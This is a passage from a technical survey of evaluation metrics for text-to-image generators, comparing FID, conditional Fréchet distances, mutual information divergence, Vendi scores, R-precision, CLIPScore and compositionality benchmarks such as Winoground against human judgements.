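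This makes it hard to say why the Inception score failed. FID also ignores the caption, but it ranked XMC-GAN and OP-GAN first and second, as the raters did. It also got the top two right in the study by Hinz and colleagues. A measure that ignores the text can therefore predict votes on caption match if better-looking pictures also tend to match better. The Inception score often failed to predict those votes, and XMC-GAN's large lead in realism over CP-GAN suggests that the score was misjudging image quality, which it was meant to measure.

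The votes are good evidence against using the Inception score to predict which generator people will prefer on MS-COCO. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of leaving the text out of the score, because image quality and agreement with the caption could vary together in all these studies. Researchers could separate the two by showing people the same pictures, once with the right captions and once with shuffled ones, and asking how well each picture matches its caption. Any difference in the ratings would then come from the text. None of these seven studies included such a test.

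## Can a score over whole sets of images be made to include the text?

The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) ignores the captions, just as the Inception score does, but researchers have extended it to include them.

### Comparing generated images with real ones

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID to remove a drawback of the Inception score, which never looks at real images. A researcher runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through the Inception network and keeps the 2,048 numbers that describe each image, called its features, instead of the label probabilities. For each set they compute the mean of the features, $\mu$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. With a hat for the generated images,

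$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu - \hat\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma + \hat\Sigma - 2(\Sigma\hat\Sigma)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is the distance between two normal distributions with these means and covariances. It is 0 if the two sets agree in both, and lower is better.

For a single feature with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula reduces to $(\mu-\hat\mu)^2 + (\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2$. We can apply this to Barratt and Sharma's example with single numbers, where the real data have mean 0 and variance 3 and the true distribution got the lowest Inception score.

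| What the generator outputs | Inception score (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| the true distribution | 1.22 | 0 |
| a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 20 | 1.53 | 7.5 |
| numbers spread evenly between −100 and 100 | 1.97 | 3,136 |

Comparing with real data reverses the order. It also helps with pictures. In the paper that proposed FID, FID tracked increasing levels of image disturbance more consistently than the Inception score did. But FID can't distinguish two sets that have the same means and covariances and differ in other ways.

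Reassigning the captions changes no image, so it changes neither $\hat\mu$ nor $\hat\Sigma$, and FID stays the same. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that draws a perfect cat when asked for a dog and a perfect dog when asked for a cat, yet has an FID close to zero. When Benny and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits, FID, like the Inception score, stayed constant.

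### Putting the captions into the distance

The simplest remedy is to compute FID separately for each class and average the results, which Benny and colleagues call the within-class FID. It compares the pictures a generator draws for "dog" with real photographs of dogs, so a generator that always draws cats for "dog" scores badly. On CIFAR-10, ACGAN and SGAN have similar FIDs (4.23 and 4.46), but their within-class FIDs are 6.84 and 17.07, which is consistent with SGAN hardly ever drawing the right class.

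The method needs many images per class, so it cannot work for captions that each occur only once. Even with 1,000 images of each digit or object, Benny and colleagues had to compute the distance on ten randomly chosen features at a time and average over 100 such choices to get stable results.

DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, avoid this problem with the Fréchet joint distance (FJD). They turn each caption into a vector as well, multiply it by a constant $\alpha$ and attach it to the image's features:

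$$v = \big(f(x),\ \alpha\, h(t)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder and $h$ the text encoder. DeVries and colleagues then apply the FID formula to these combined vectors, comparing real images and their captions with generated images and theirs. The covariance matrix now includes the covariance between image and text features, which changes when the pairs are shuffled. When $\alpha = 0$, the captions have no effect and FJD equals FID. They recommend choosing $\alpha$ so that the image vectors and text vectors have the same average length.

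Soloveitchik, Diskin and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Frechet Inception Distance*, ask instead how far apart the real and generated images are for a given input, and average over the inputs. If the features follow normal distributions, the result (CFID) needs only means and covariances:

$$\mathrm{CFID} = \|\mu-\hat\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big[(\Sigma_{xt}-\hat\Sigma_{xt})\,\Sigma_{tt}^{-1}(\Sigma_{tx}-\hat\Sigma_{tx})\big] + \mathrm{Tr}\big[\Sigma_{x|t}+\hat\Sigma_{x|t}-2(\Sigma_{x|t}^{1/2}\hat\Sigma_{x|t}\Sigma_{x|t}^{1/2})^{1/2}\big]$$

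The first term compares the average images. The second compares $\Sigma_{xt}$, the covariance between image and text features, in the real and generated pairs. The third compares the variety that remains when the text is fixed, $\Sigma_{x|t} = \Sigma_{xx} - \Sigma_{xt}\Sigma_{tt}^{-1}\Sigma_{tx}$. Shuffling the captions changes the second and third terms but not the first.

For example, suppose the text feature is 1 for "a dog" and −1 for "a cat", and the image feature is 1 for a picture of a dog and −1 for a picture of a cat. The two captions are equally common, and the real pairs always match. The generators behave as in the earlier example with four captions.

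| Generator | Correct pictures | FID | FJD ($\alpha = 1$) | CFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faithful | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half-faithful | 75% | 0 | 0.54 | 1 |
| random | 50% | 0 | 1.17 | 2 |
| swapping | 0% | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both new distances rank the swapping generator last, whereas BCIS could not distinguish it from the faithful one. They can do this because the real pairs show what the images for each caption should look like. Soloveitchik and colleagues prove that the joint distance approaches the conditional one as $\alpha$ grows, if the real and generated sets have the same distribution of inputs.

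DeVries and colleagues tested FJD on real photographs from CUB by swapping captions between birds. They used CUB's lists of attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape, to measure how badly each new caption fitted. FID stayed constant, while FJD rose as the captions fitted worse.

They also trained versions of ACGAN on handwritten digits, varying the weight $\lambda$ given to drawing the requested digit, much as Xu and colleagues had varied the matching loss of AttnGAN.

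| Weight $\lambda$ | FID | FJD | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56.87 | 79.65 | 12.22% |
| 1 | 62.39 | 65.31 | 74.90% |
| 5 | 115.23 | 119.10 | 98.01% |

Choosing the weight by FID would produce a generator that draws the right digit barely more often than chance. FJD leads to a much better choice, but the generator still gets a quarter of the digits wrong because FJD trades accuracy against image quality in a single number. That trade-off depends on $\alpha$, which the data do not determine.

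CFID can reverse FID's ranking in the same way. Soloveitchik and colleagues compared two generators, MUNIT and PIX2PIX, that had to produce a face from a rotated input picture. MUNIT produced slightly more realistic faces but ignored the input. It had a better FID than PIX2PIX (37.02 against 41.23) but a much worse CFID (91.82 against 62.39).

Such reversals seem to be rare among generators trained on matched pairs. DeVries and colleagues found that FJD and FID ranked most existing models alike, including three text-to-image generators for birds. They suggest that these models use their conditions in similar ways, so the ranking depends on image quality. Soloveitchik and colleagues report the same for CFID. The joint measures are therefore good at detecting a generator that ignores its input, but there is little evidence that they can distinguish between two generators that both follow it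 fairly well.

These scores also depend on what information the encoders keep. In another test, DeVries and colleagues used pictures of simple shapes and swapped the conditions of shapes that differed only in position. FJD rose when the condition was a box marking where the shape should be, but stayed constant when the condition was only a class label such as "heart". With captions, FJD would similarly fail to detect a swap between "left of" and "right of" if the text encoder lost the difference between them.

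Koo and colleagues applied the conditional distance to text-to-image generation, using newer image and text encoders, and called the result cFreD. They compared it with human preferences on three collections of prompts. The last two columns give the squared correlation with those preferences.

| Collection | Sources compared | Reference images | cFreD | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 9 generators and real photographs | the image people liked best | 0.97 | 0.70 |
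| Parti-Prompts | 4 generators | the image people liked best | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| MS-COCO | 9 generators | the original photograph | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The value of 0.97 looks impressive, but I would not put much weight on it.

In the first two collections, the references are the images that won the votes, so a generator that people like is compared largely with its own images. With independent photographs as references, the value falls to 0.33. cFreD still orders 67% of the pairs of generators there as people do, compared with 42% for FID. But the votes record overall preference, so they don't show how much of this advantage comes from the text.

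### Mutual Information Divergence

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Mutual Information Divergence*, start from the mutual information behind the Inception score and replace the label with the caption. Their score (MID) works like this:

1. Take a large set of real images with their captions, for example 30,000 pairs from MS-COCO.
2. Turn each image into a vector $x$ and each caption into a vector $t$ with CLIP's two encoders.
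3. Fit one normal distribution to the image vectors, one to the caption vectors and one to the joined vectors $z = (x, t)$.
4. For each generated image and its caption, use these three distributions to compute the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the probability of the pair with the probability it would have if image and caption were unrelated.
5. Average the PMI over all generated pairs.

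For normal distributions, the PMI is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x;t) = \ln\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} = I(X;T) + \tfrac12\big(D^2(x) + D^2(t) - D^2(z)\big)$$

with

$$I(X;T) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{\det\Sigma_x \det\Sigma_t}{\det\Sigma_z}, \qquad D^2(x) = (x-\mu_x)^\top\Sigma_x^{-1}(x-\mu_x)$$

$I(X;T)$ is the mutual information of the real pairs, so it is the same for every image under test. $D^2$ measures how unusual a vector is among the real ones. If an image and a caption are each ordinary but their combination is unusual, $D^2(z)$ is large and the PMI is low. A higher MID is better, and MID can be negative.

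MID can penalise consistent mislabelling because it uses real pairs of images and captions. We can also write the PMI as $\ln p(t|x) - \ln p(t)$, which measures how much more probable the picture makes its caption, as estimated from the real pairs. Real photographs of cats rarely have the caption "a dog", so a picture of a cat makes that caption less probable, even if the generator draws a cat for it every time.

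Kim and colleagues relate MID to the KL divergence. If the captions have the same distribution in both sets, one can rearrange their result into

$$\mathrm{MID} = I(\hat X;\hat T) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(t|\hat x)\,\|\,p(t|\hat x)\big)$$

The first term is the dependence between generated images and their captions. The second subtracts a penalty if that dependence differs from the one in real pairs. Suppose images and captions have one feature each, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 in the real pairs:

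| Generated pairs | Correlation | Their own mutual information | MID |
|---|---|---|---|
| matched like the real ones | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| unrelated | 0 | 0 | −1.27 |
| consistently swapped | −0.8 | 0.51 | −3.04 |

Mutual information alone gives the swapped pairs full marks, while MID puts them far below unrelated ones.

Kim and colleagues took real images from four captioned collections, two of everyday scenes, one of birds and one of celebrity faces, and shuffled the captions of a growing share. Mutual information responded in much the same way in all four. CLIPScore, which is based on the similarity between the CLIP vectors of an image and its caption, responded at a different rate in each. They attribute this to the narrow range of the bird and face images, where even a wrong caption is fairly similar to the picture. Random shuffling destroys the dependence between image and text,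 so plain mutual information passes this test too. Swapping captions consistently would have preserved that dependence and tested the advantage of using the real pairs.

They then checked whether MID orders single images correctly, using two sets of ratings. They constructed the first from 30,000 captions, giving a real photograph 4 points, an image generated from its caption 3, an image generated from a caption with one wrong object 2, and a generated image with a random caption 1. For the second, five people rated how well each of 2,000 generated images matched its caption, from 1 to 4, and the median became the image's rating. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation times 100, which is 100 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

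| Ratings | Generator | MID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| constructed | LAFITE | 87.3 | 52.2 |
| constructed | VQ-Diffusion | 82.0 | 70.9 |
| human | both | 12.4 | 11.1 |

MID leads by 35 points in the first row, but by only about one point when people do the rating. The constructed ratings are much easier to reproduce. Their four grades are equally common, so half of all comparisons between different grades are between a photograph and a generated image. A measure that recognised photographs and guessed about everything else would score 50. MID is well placed to recognise photographs because its distributions come from real ones. To reach 87.3, it must also have separated the other grades well, but these include captions picked at random, which are usually far from matching the image.

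The results also depend on the generator. LAFITE uses CLIP's encoders in training, and CLIPScore gave some of its images higher scores than real photographs. With VQ-Diffusion, which uses only CLIP's text encoder, CLIPScore does much better and MID's lead falls to 11 points.

The human-rated set contains no photographs and no deliberate mismatches, and most of its ratings lie close together. If there were no ties, a correlation of 12.4 would mean that MID orders about 56% of the pairs of images as people do, compared with 50% for guessing. The sampling error of such a correlation with 2,000 images is about 1.5, so the difference between 12.4 and 11.1 is weak evidence that MID is better. Noise in the ratings may have lowered both correlations, but the test still gives no reason to trust MID to rank two generated images that both roughly fit their captions.

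MID's sensitivity also varies with the kind of error. Kim and colleagues scored a photograph, an image generated from the right caption and an image generated from an altered caption, and counted how often the altered caption's image scored lowest. Chance would give 33%. The rate was 84% when the altered word named an object, but only 44% to 48% when it concerned number, colour or position. With a smaller version of CLIP, MID did no better than chance on those three.

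The encoder can also change the ranking of generators. A public version of GLIDE, trained on filtered data, has the second-best MID of seven generators with the larger version of CLIP but the fourth-best with the smaller one. It has the worst FID of the seven. Kim and colleagues suggest that the filtering harmed its images' resemblance to MS-COCO more than their match with the captions.

### Variety from the captions and variety from the model

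Including the text also changes what diversity means. A set of pictures may be varied because the captions are varied, or because the model draws different pictures for similar captions. The Inception score and FID do not distinguish between the two.

Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, separate them by extending the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. To compute the Vendi score, a researcher fills a table $K_X$ with the similarity of every pair of images, from 0 to 1, and divides it by the number of images $n$. The eigenvalues of the result add up to 1, like probabilities, so they have an entropy $H$, and the score is $e^H$. Jalali and colleagues make a second table $K_T$ for the captions and multiply the two tables entry by entry, so that two pairs count as similar only if both their images and their captions are.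 Then

$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \underbrace{e^{H(X|T)}}_{\text{Conditional-Vendi}} \times \underbrace{e^{I(X;T)}}_{\text{Information-Vendi}}, \qquad H(X|T) = H\big(\tfrac1n K_X \odot K_T\big) - H\big(\tfrac1n K_T\big)$$

The first factor measures variety that the captions don't account for, and the second measures variety that they do. This resembles the split into WCIS and BCIS, but it uses similarities instead of class labels, so it works even if every caption occurs only once.

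For the four earlier captions, "a dog", "a cat", "a bus" and "a pizza", we can suppose that any two different pictures have a similarity of 0, as do any two different captions.

| Generator | Vendi | Conditional-Vendi | Information-Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| one correct picture for each caption | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| five correct pictures for each caption | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| one of four pictures at random, whatever the caption | 4 | 4 | 1 |
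| one picture for each caption, consistently swapped | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Conditional-Vendi rewards the second generator for drawing several dogs, but it also gives the random generator a high score. Shuffling the second generator's captions would raise its Conditional-Vendi from 5 to 20. The score therefore depends on the text, but worse agreement can raise it just as greater diversity does. The same shuffle would lower Information-Vendi from 4 to 1, although Information-Vendi, like BCIS, can't detect the consistent swap.

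Jalali and colleagues tested the split by having the generator SDXL draw up to ten kinds of animal. As the number of kinds grew, the Vendi score rose whether or not the prompts named the animals. Conditional-Vendi rose clearly when the prompts said just "an animal", but only slightly when they named the kind. This is the correct behavior, because a model that draws a fox when asked for "a fox" adds no variety of its own.

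*Scendi Score* (Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia, 2024) makes a similar separation using covariances. It computes the best linear prediction of each image's CLIP vector from its caption's vector, then measures the entropy of what is left over. The leftover covariance has the same form as $\Sigma_{x|t}$ in CFID. In the paper's example, the first set of pictures shows many breeds of cat and dog for similar prompts, and the second shows the same breeds in many situations that the prompts describe. The Vendi score is higher for the second set, but the Scendi score is higher for the first, where the model supplied the variety.

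Both scores depend on the chosen encoders, and Conditional-Vendi also needs many images. Its value had not stabilized after 25,000 images, so Jalali and colleagues recommend a version that keeps only the largest eigenvalues and stabilizes by about 15,000.

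## How well do retrieval and embedding similarity measure agreement?

A more direct way to include the text is to score each generated image against its own caption and average the results. Usually, one encoder turns the image into a vector and another turns the caption into a vector of the same length. If the encoders are well trained, the two vectors point in similar directions when the caption fits the image.

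### From similarity to retrieval

*Photographic Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Hierarchically-nested Adversarial Network*, which presents the generator HDGAN, introduced an early score of this kind, visual-semantic similarity. Its developers wanted an automatic measure of agreement because human ratings are expensive. The score is the cosine similarity between the image vector $v$ and the caption vector $t$:

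$$c(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The encoders learn from real photographs with captions. Training penalises them unless each photograph is more similar to its own caption than to a wrong caption by at least 0.2, and each caption is more similar to its own photograph than to a wrong photograph by the same margin.

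| Images | CUB | Oxford-102 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| real photographs | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.426 |
| HDGAN | 0.246 | 0.296 | 0.199 |
| StackGAN | 0.228 | 0.278 | not reported |

The similarity values are meaningful mainly in comparison with the first row, which gives the scores for real photographs. HDGAN's 0.246 for birds is about four fifths of the real photographs' score. The spread around each score is also large, about 0.15. If that is the standard deviation across images, roughly a third of the real bird photographs match their captions less well than HDGAN's average image does.

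R-precision turns the similarity into a success rate by comparing the true caption with wrong ones. Xu and colleagues borrowed it from document retrieval, where one asks how many of the top $R$ results are relevant. Here only one caption is right, so $R = 1$. The procedure is as follows:

1. Generate an image from a caption that the generator has not seen in training.
2. Turn the image into a vector with the image encoder.
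3. Pick 99 other captions at random and turn all 100 captions into vectors with the text encoder.
4. Rank the captions by their cosine similarity to the image.
5. Count a success if the true caption comes first.
6. Repeat this for 30,000 images and report the share of successes.

Both scores change when the captions are reassigned, but the Inception score does not. In the earlier example of four clear pictures of a dog, a cat, a bus and a pizza, the four captions are the candidates. Suppose each picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the caption that describes it. The dog and the cat have 0.20 to each other's captions, and every other combination has 0.10.

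| Captions | Mean similarity | R-precision | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all correct | 0.30 | 100% | 4 |
| dog and cat exchanged | 0.25 | 50% | 4 |
| dog and cat exchanged, bus and pizza exchanged | 0.15 | 0% | 4 |

The last row is for the swapping generator, which got the highest possible BCIS. Its R-precision is zero because the encoders learned from real pairs which images match the word "dog".

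R-precision uses only the order of the captions. An image whose true caption scores barely higher than the others counts as much as one whose true caption scores far higher. The difficulty of the test also depends on the 99 wrong captions. On MS-COCO these might be about giraffes, bedrooms and traffic, so the true caption can rank first even if the image doesn't match it closely.

### Generated images that beat photographs

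Hinz and colleagues computed an R-precision of 68.58% for real MS-COCO photographs. Every generator with an R-precision in their comparison scored higher, including DM-GAN at 91.87% and MirrorGAN, the lowest, at 74.52%. People wrote the captions to describe these photographs, so R-precision was not a reliable measure of agreement here.

The likely cause is the same confound that affected the comparison of bird generators. Many generators are trained with AttnGAN's encoders and later scored with them, so they can learn to produce features that raise the score, whether or not a person would see those features.

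Hinz and colleagues suggest that the generators learned to paint backgrounds. They noticed that images tended to be very white if the caption mentioned "snow" or "ski", very blue for "surf" or "beach", and very green for "grass" or "savanna". If the caption is "a person stands on a snowy hill" and none of the 99 other captions mentions snow, a white picture is enough to retrieve the right caption. A real photograph may do worse because the person covers much of the snow.

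The results in "Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis" are stronger evidence against R-precision than the paper points out. Without the separate part that draws objects, the paper's generator, OP-GAN, produced images that were mostly background, and the object detector's success rate (SOA-C) fell from 34.5% to 16.6%. R-precision fell from 89.0% to 72.7%, but that is still higher than the value for real photographs.

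### Changing the encoder

The obvious fix is to score images with encoders that no generator has trained against. *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Park, Azadi and colleagues, 2021) and *TISE* both use CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. *TISE* compares the two versions of R-precision on MS-COCO. It also reports ratings from 40 people, who scored images for 50 captions from 1 to 5, considering both how well each image matched its caption and how natural it looked. The last column gives their ratings as a percentage of the maximum.

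| Images | R-precision, AttnGAN's encoders | R-precision, CLIP | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackGAN | 72.03% | 38.46% | 28.45% |
| AttnGAN | 83.76% | 50.92% | 37.40% |
| DM-GAN | 92.23% | 65.91% | 41.47% |
| CP-GAN | 93.59% | 70.36% | 43.73% |
| AttnGAN++ | 96.39% | 73.37% | 45.01% |
| real photographs | 67.35% | 83.65% | 99.82% |

CLIP moves the photographs from last place to first. It does not change the order of the five generators, which already matched the human order. The gap between the best generator and the photographs still looks much too small, at 10 points compared with 55 in the human ratings, although some of the human gap must be due to naturalness.

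StackGAN scores higher than the photographs in the first column, even though it is older than AttnGAN's encoders and so can't have trained against them. Perhaps the encoders give generated pictures higher scores for some other reason. But the figures for StackGAN may also be wrong, because *TISE* gives StackGAN's CLIP-based R-precision as 38.46% in one place and 9.10% in another, while the two values for each of the other generators agree to within 1.3 points.

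Park and colleagues found that the choice of encoder can change how generators rank on collections of bird and flower images. After fine-tuning CLIP on both collections, they compared DM-GAN and ControlGAN, which train against AttnGAN's encoders, with DF-GAN, which doesn't. The table shows results for one of their two test sets for each collection.

| Generator | Birds: AttnGAN's encoders | Birds: CLIP | Flowers: AttnGAN's encoders | Flowers: CLIP |
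|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-GAN | 64.59% | 53.52% | 61.19% | 49.07% |
| ControlGAN | 56.35% | 39.48% | 56.06% | 33.18% |
| DF-GAN | 32.83% | 29.12% | 41.52% | 43.54% |

With CLIP, DF-GAN overtakes ControlGAN on flowers. On birds it is still last, but it trails ControlGAN by 10 points instead of 24. Among the eight bird generators discussed earlier, DF-GAN had a high Inception score but a low R-precision. The encoders probably account for some of that low value, but not all of it.

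Park and colleagues also showed that the repaired measure, CLIP-based R-precision, can detect a loss of agreement that FID misses. They changed the adjectives in captions to turn familiar combinations, such as "red beak", into ones absent from the training data, such as "blue beak". For DM-GAN's birds with new colours, FID barely changed (14.38 and 14.31), while R-precision fell from 53.5% to 42.1%. Human judges confirmed the fall when they saw each image with both versions of the caption and chose the one that fitted better. The majority picked the right caption for 88% of the images with familiar combinations and 65% of those with new ones.

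These choices also allow a much stricter test of the encoders, since the two captions differ by only a word or two. The table shows how often each pair of encoders matched the human raters' choice of caption, and how often a single rater agreed with the others.

| | Birds, colour | Birds, shape | Flowers, colour | Flowers, shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN's encoders | 54.9% | 52.7% | 52.3% | 48.0% |
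| CLIP | 56.4% | 52.2% | 65.3% | 52.0% |
| one person | 81.7% | 70.0% | 80.5% | 68.8% |

Random guessing would match people's judgements about half the time. With about 200 images per column, chance can easily shift these values by three or four points, so only CLIP's result for flower colours is clearly better than guessing. R-precision with CLIP can therefore show that a generator has got worse on average, but CLIP is unreliable for checking whether a particular bird has a blue beak.

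### CLIPScore

CLIPScore comes from the reverse task, in which a program writes a caption for a photograph. Researchers usually graded such captions by comparing them with several that people had written for the same photograph. This penalises a good caption that happens to use other words. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed to compare the caption with the photograph itself:

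$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(t,v) = 2.5 \times \max\big(\cos(t,v),\, 0\big)$$

Here $v$ and $t$ are the vectors that CLIP's two encoders produce for the image and the caption. Hessel and colleagues recommend putting "A photo depicts" before the caption. In practice the cosine lies between about 0 and 0.4, and the factor 2.5 only makes the scores easier to read by stretching that range to roughly 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the caption is right. Many papers on image generation leave out the factor and report the cosine itself.

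CLIPScore works well for its original purpose, grading captions. Its rank correlation with experts' ratings of how well captions described photographs, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 51.2 (out of 100). The best earlier measure that relied on human captions reached 50.1, and BLEU-4, a common measure that counts shared word sequences, reached 30.8. Hessel and colleagues also tested it on 32,000 photographs, each with a correct caption and a copy of that caption with one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. Researchers still use it to grade captions, for example in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

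These results may not carry over to image generators. Both tests compare different captions for one photograph, whereas comparing generators means comparing several generated images for one caption. When Kim and colleagues compared CLIPScore with human ratings of 2,000 generated images, the correlation was only 11.1, compared with 51.2 for the captions rated by experts. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because some of those captions had nothing to do with the photograph, which made them easy to rank. Still, the higher correlation for captions is no reason to expect a similar one for generated images.

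### Do the vectors register word order?

Two captions can contain the same words but describe very different pictures, such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 pairs of captions like this, with a matching image for each caption. Some pairs swap objects, some swap attributes or relations, and a few swap numbers (three people and two windows, or two people and three windows).

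Write $s(C,I)$ for a model's score for caption $C$ and image $I$. A model passes the caption test if it prefers the right caption for both images,

$$s(C_0,I_0) > s(C_1,I_0) \quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_0,I_1)$$

and the image test if it prefers the right image for both captions,

$$s(C_0,I_0) > s(C_0,I_1) \quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_1,I_0)$$

To pass both, the two correct pairs must get the two highest of the four scores. With random scores, this happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders.

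| | Caption test | Image test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |
| random scores | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |

The image test most resembles comparing generators, and CLIP does worse on it than random scores would. This would be expected from a model that is not very sensitive to word order. If both captions have nearly the same vector, the image that scores higher for one caption also scores higher for the other, so the model gets one of the two wrong. CLIP did best on 26 pairs in which swapping the words changes their meanings, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", and passed the caption test on 81% of them.

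Some of the pairs are hard for other reasons. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis which found that 19.5% of them require complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. But these pairs can't account for CLIP's result. CLIP passed both tests on 32 of the 400 pairs. Even if all 32 were among the 272 pairs outside these two groups, CLIP would have passed only 12% of those 272.

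A much larger test gave similar results. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) made more than 50,000 cases from photographs with labelled objects. In each case, a model has to choose between a correct caption and one with two things swapped, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For relations ("the horse is eating the grass" or "the grass is eating the horse"), CLIP was right 59% of the time, averaged over the relations. For attributes ("the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door"), it was right 62% of the time.

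Yuksekgonul and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP using captions with their words reordered as extra wrong answers. Its accuracy on relations rose to 80%, but this probably overstates how much the model learned about pictures. Anyone can rule out "the grass is eating the horse" without looking at the photograph, and a text encoder can learn to do the same. This doesn't work for "to the left of" and "to the right of", where either order is equally plausible.

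| Relation | CLIP | CLIP after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| eating | 57% | 100% |
| wearing | 47% | 99% |
| to the left of | 49% | 50% |
| to the right of | 49% | 50% |

For left and right the extra training achieved nothing.

The researchers also explain why ordinary retrieval tests had not revealed the problem. CLIP ranked a matching caption first for 50.3% of 5,000 MS-COCO photographs, and for 34.1% even after the words of every caption had been shuffled into nonsense. BLIP, another model, fell from 81.4% to 69.0%. So a model can do quite well at retrieval by matching single words to things in the picture. R-precision is an even easier test of this kind, because it compares the correct caption with only 99 random ones. If the caption describes a dog in front of a bicycle, an image with the bicycle in front will usually pass too.

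There is less evidence on counting. Mutual Information Divergence, which uses CLIP's vectors, did much worse when the number was wrong than when the object was wrong, but that test also depended on whether the generator had drawn the requested number.

### Newer encoders

CLIP dates from 2021, and better encoders have replaced it in many uses. One is SigLIP, a similar pair of encoders from 2023 with a different training objective. *Long Story Short* (2025) says it "performs strongly" on Winoground. That claim must be relative to other encoders or refer to another version of SigLIP, because *Beyond Image-Text Pairs* (2026) reports that a large version passed both tests on only 3.75% of the pairs, fewer than the original CLIP. Extra training on small differences in meaning raised the share to 7.25%, or 29 of the 400 pairs, whereas random scores would pass about 67.

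Results on other tests are more encouraging. In SugarCrepe, a model must choose between a correct and a slightly wrong caption for an MS-COCO photograph. According to *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025), the successor test, SugarCrepe++, is harder because it adds a second correct caption in different words, so a model can't succeed just by noticing which words differ. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), which calls SugarCrepe "hackable", presents a further training method that improves SigLIP on both tests without deliberately wrong captions. Some of the published gains may be inflated, since several methods train on MS-COCO, the source of the test photographs.

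So further training helps, but the one Winoground result from 2026 is still below chance. These papers cover only a few models, so another pair of encoders might do better. The use of two separate encoders doesn't fully explain the low scores, because Thrush and colleagues also tested models that process the image and the caption together, and in 2022 none of those passed both tests more often than random scores would.

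### What the scores are good for

CLIP-based scores are useful for finding large failures. CLIPScore and R-precision should drop when a generator ignores its captions or often draws the wrong object, since CLIP is good at detecting wrong nouns. The scores are also reasonable for comparing settings of a single generator over thousands of captions, as in the experiments with guidance. In both cases, it helps to score real photographs with the same encoder, because if generated images score higher than the photographs, the score has stopped measuring agreement.

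The photographs are only a partial safeguard, however, because CLIP is no longer independent of all the generators it is used to evaluate. LAFITE trains with CLIP's encoders, and DALL-E's developers used CLIP to select its pictures, which also favours images that CLIP scores highly. Using CLIP to compare such a generator with one that never used it has the same flaw as the original R-precision. Evaluating with a different encoder solves this only until someone trains a generator with that encoder too.

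A small lead in CLIPScore also doesn't show that a generator is better at colours, numbers or positions. A more targeted test replaces the 99 random captions with a single caption that differs in the detail of interest. *TISE* does this for position. It generates an image from a caption such as "a man is in front of the blue car", then checks whether CLIP scores that caption higher than one with "behind". All ten generators in its comparison scored between 33% and 49%, below the 50% that guessing would give. It lists real photographs at 100%, but this is presumably an assumption, since CLIP was right only 56% of the time about "behind" in the tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The generators may well be bad at placing objects, but these scores can't establish it, because CLIP can hardly tell "in front of" from "behind".

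## Can agreement be measured by checking what the image shows?

A researcher can use other programs to find out what an image shows and check the result against the caption, rather than comparing two vectors. For the caption "two red apples to the left of a blue cup", an image can get six things right or wrong: the apples, their number, their colour, the cup, its colour, and the position of the apples. The methods differ in how many of the six they check and how often they make mistakes.

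### Describing the image in words

One approach is to have a captioning program describe the generated image and then measure how similar its description is to the original caption. The usual formulas, such as BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr, mainly count shared words and short word sequences. Hinz and colleagues point out that they therefore penalise a correct description that uses different words.

Suppose the program describes three images of apples and a cup, each time accurately:

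| Description | Does the image match our caption? | Words shared with the caption | Word pairs shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a blue cup to the right of two red apples" | yes | 9 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| "a mug with a pair of apples beside it" | it may | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| "two red apples to the right of a blue cup" | no | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 |

The image with the apples on the wrong side gets the best overlap. The second description also leaves out the colours and the side, so even a careful reader couldn't check them.

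In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared four of these formulas with people's ratings of 800 generated images and found rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Hinz and colleagues computed a lower CIDEr score for MS-COCO photographs (0.795) than for images from DM-GAN (0.823), even though the DM-GAN images are easy to tell from photographs.

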